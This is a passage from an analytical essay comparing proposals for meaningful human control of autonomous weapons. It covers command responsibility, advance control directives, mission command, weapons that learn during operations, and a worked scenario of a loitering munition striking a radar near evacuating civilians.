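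Lewis would apply the same approach to autonomous weapons. States would combine careful planning, national policies, testing and lessons from past operations into a "safety net", in which one measure might catch what another missed. They would start with easier settings, such as under water, and move to harder ones only after learning from the results.

He thinks obeying the law isn't enough, and compares autonomous weapons to early self-driving cars. In a 2015 study he cites, these cars had five times as many crashes as ordinary ones, yet were never at fault. They followed the rules but failed to anticipate other drivers. Similarly, a lawful attack can still kill civilians whom better planning would have saved.

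Lewis's proposal addresses only half of the compliance assumption. It gives an honest operator fewer chances to misjudge a target, but does little to stop an operator or commander who knowingly attacks a civilian target, because it is meant to prevent unintended attacks.

### What a commander needs

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, takes more account of people who might not obey. Miller, a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control as the control that a commander needs to prevent and investigate violations by her forces, as the doctrine of command responsibility requires. On this model, an autonomous weapon must allow her to do three things:

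- understand what it can and can't do, and explain this to her forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- find out why it did something unexpected.

Miller gives the example of a weapon that hunts tanks and, in tests, misidentifies civilian vehicles slightly more often than a person would. The commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours when there is little traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she might also need to mark places where it may not fire, such as hospitals and crowded districts. If it still can't tell tanks from civilian vehicles there, a person must supervise it, and she must decide in advance what it should do if the enemy jams the link. If the attack is lawful only because a person is supervising it, the weapon must stop attacking when the link is jammed.

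This proposal is the most practical because it connects the amount of control to test results and to a particular place. It assumes that the commander, rather than the operator, will obey the law, but it also gives her a reason to do so, since she may face prosecution if she ignores those results.

Miller is less convincing on accidents. He argues that a weapon's unintended action can be unforeseeable only once, because the commander must then investigate and prevent a repetition. But a complex weapon can fail in many ways. It might mistake a crane for a missile launcher and later mistake a combine harvester for a tank, and each failure would be the first of its kind. Miller accepts that if investigators can't discover why the software acted as it did, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

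### Orders written in advance

A commander who limits where and when a weapon operates could also specify how it responds to particular events. In 2023 the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives that patients write in case they become unable to decide about their treatment. A commander would think carefully about possible situations and authorise the weapon's response to each one beforehand. Devitt intended the directives for operations too fast for people to follow or too slow for them to stay focused.

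The medical comparison also shows the weakness of the idea. Patients often can't foresee what will happen to them, so doctors and relatives have to interpret their directives, but nobody can interpret the directive of a munition that has no communications link. If the directive doesn't cover what the munition encounters, the outcome depends on the default that the commander or the engineers chose.

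In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving autonomous systems more freedom and having people command them much as an officer commands a unit. They call meaningful human control a limiting concept that assumes machines have little autonomy and people micromanage them. They use Australian doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders.

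Their model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and her subordinates work out how to achieve it. This works because they understand her intention and can depart from the plan when it no longer makes sense. A lieutenant ordered to disable a radar knows without being told that his commander doesn't want him to kill a hundred refugees beside it, whereas a munition has only the information and instructions that engineers and users have put into it.

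Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, since they answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Command may describe the officer's role well, but it requires more trust than control does, because she has to rely on the machine to do what a competent subordinate would do. The evidence for that trust would have to come from the kind of testing that Cummings found lacking.

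### Weapons that keep learning

All these proposals assume that a weapon will behave in flight as it did in trials. Lewis warned that traditional testing would not suit systems that change over time. If a munition adjusts its software during a war, its certification applies to an earlier version, and the commander's understanding of it may also be out of date.

For such weapons, more human control during attacks could even make compliance worse. Suppose a munition learns from its supervisors by treating each approval as proof that it had found a real target. A tired supervisor mistakes several farm trucks for military ones and approves strikes on them. The munition becomes more likely to classify trucks of this type as military, and the following week it attacks them, without her knowledge, in an area where nobody is supervising it. Without her approvals, its error rate would have stayed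 the same as in testing.

The argument is a good reason to control when a weapon learns, but not to give up supervision. It applies only to weapons that learn from their operators' decisions, and a supervisor who is more accurate than the weapon would improve the weapon. A force can also avoid the problem by preventing the software from changing during operations. Engineers could collect the supervisors' decisions, compare them with what investigators later found on the ground, and retrain and retest the weapon before its next use.

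### A radar near a town

An invented mission shows what each proposal would have to achieve. Enemy forces have mobile air-defence radars on farmland north of a town. On Tuesday planners study the area, find no civilians near the radars, and approve an attack on any radar inside a 30-square-kilometre box. At noon on Thursday an officer launches a loitering munition that recognises radar signals, can search for four hours, and has no communications link.

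Shells begin to fall on the town at one o'clock, and the mayor sends the residents north, away from the shelling. By half past two, several hundred people are resting in a field. When a radar beside the field switches on, the munition correctly identifies it and dives at it.

Nothing has malfunctioned, and the radar is a military objective. But the harm to the people in the field may well be excessive, and nobody has weighed it against the advantage of destroying this radar. The officer may not have broken the law if she couldn't have expected anyone to be there. Investigators should still ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a two-day-old assessment and choose a weapon that nobody could call back when the target area was so close to a town in a war zone.

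| Proposal | What could have prevented the strike | What someone had to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the target | An approval that expired unless someone confirmed that the area was still empty | That civilians might enter the area |
| Certifying the weapon | Trials with people close to working radars | That a weapon built to find radars would also need to notice people |
| Control across the targeting process | A fresh check before launch, and a way to pass on news afterwards | That the assessment would go out of date |
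| Lewis's earlier planning | Asking where the residents would go if fighting reached the town | The evacuation and its likely direction |
| Miller's limits | A shorter search, or a no-fire area around likely refuges | For the no-fire area, where people would gather |
| An advance control directive | An order to hold fire unless headquarters renewed permission every 20 minutes | Only that something important might change |

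Certifying the weapon helps least, because the munition could have a perfect record of recognising radars and still kill everyone in the field. Its sensor detects radio signals, not people. Cummings imagines a future weapon that detects a child in the last seconds and diverts to a less harmful place. Such a weapon might have spared the people in the field, but testers would have to certify its response to bystanders as well as its ability to find targets.

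The directive is the most robust because its author only has to recognise that her knowledge will become less reliable, not guess that the mayor will send people north. But the directive needs a communications link, which this munition lacks. If the munition had a link and the enemy jammed it, the munition would stop attacking, and the radar would survive to guide missiles at the officer's own aircraft.

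Without a link, she can still reduce the risk by checking the area again and shortening the search. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that something will invalidate the assessment, the chance that it is still valid after *t* hours is 0.95ᵗ.

| Age of the assessment at launch | Length of the search | Chance that it is invalid by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 4 hours | 93% |
| 48 hours | 30 minutes | 92% |
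| Just checked | 4 hours | 19% |
| Just checked | 30 minutes | 2.5% |

With these figures, a strict time limit on the munition achieves almost nothing if the officer relies on Tuesday's assessment. Miller's limits on time and area work only if the assessment is constantly updated, as Ekelhof describes. The calculation is too simple, because an evacuation is far more likely once shells start to fall than on a quiet afternoon, so the officer has another reason to ask what both sides plan to do near the town that day.

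### Certifiers and commanders are people too

One objection to all these proposals is that the people who act earlier have the same human weaknesses as the operator. An engineer can be overconfident, an analyst can see what she expects to see, and a commander can want revenge. Heller raises this objection and replies that the important difference is when people decide. Soldiers and supervisors decide during combat, while programmers and the people who activate weapons decide in "the cooler moments before combat begins".

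He relies on psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Most of the biases he discusses come from fast thinking, and the only proven remedy he finds is to make people slow down, which a programmer or planner can do. She is less likely to be exhausted, frightened or angry, and she doesn't have to watch several screens while responding to a weapon in real time. She can also study how the weapon performed on earlier missions before deciding whether to trust it.

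Early decisions also leave better evidence. Testers can run the same scene through a weapon's software repeatedly to see how often it errs, but they can't make an operator repeat a real attack. A planner's file can show which map she used and who reviewed it, and a colleague can correct the file before anyone fires.

This is a good reply for honest mistakes, as long as planners and testers actually have the time. The reviewers had time before the Belgrade strike and still missed the error. When a military runs out of prepared targets, or a government rushes a new weapon into service during a war, planners and testers may work under much the same pressure as operators.

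An early mistake can also do more damage, because a force may repeat it in every attack. Suppose operators make 1,000 separate attacks and get 20 of them wrong. Suppose also that a certified weapon, making the same number of attacks, has a 95 per cent chance of getting none wrong and a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 wrong because the certifiers missed a serious flaw. The weapon's expected number of wrong attacks is 15, so it is better on average, but when certification fails it kills many more people than the operators would have. A force could limit the damage by using the weapon on a small scale at first and stopping after the first unexplained strike, but officers hundreds of kilometres away may not notice that the strike was wrong.

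Heller's reply is much weaker for deliberate violations. Planners away from the fighting may feel less rage, but governments can adopt unlawful policies calmly, and extra time makes them easier to organise. An official can also deceive himself for ordinary reasons. The manufacturer wants to sell the weapon, the service that ordered it wants it in use, and the officer who chose it may want a promotion.

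Cummings's plan to end the manufacturers' indemnity addresses one of these incentives, and Miller's threat of prosecution addresses another. Neither helps much if the government that wants the weapon also runs the tests and decides whom to prosecute. An outside inspector could repeat the tests and read the planners' files, but she would need the state's permission.
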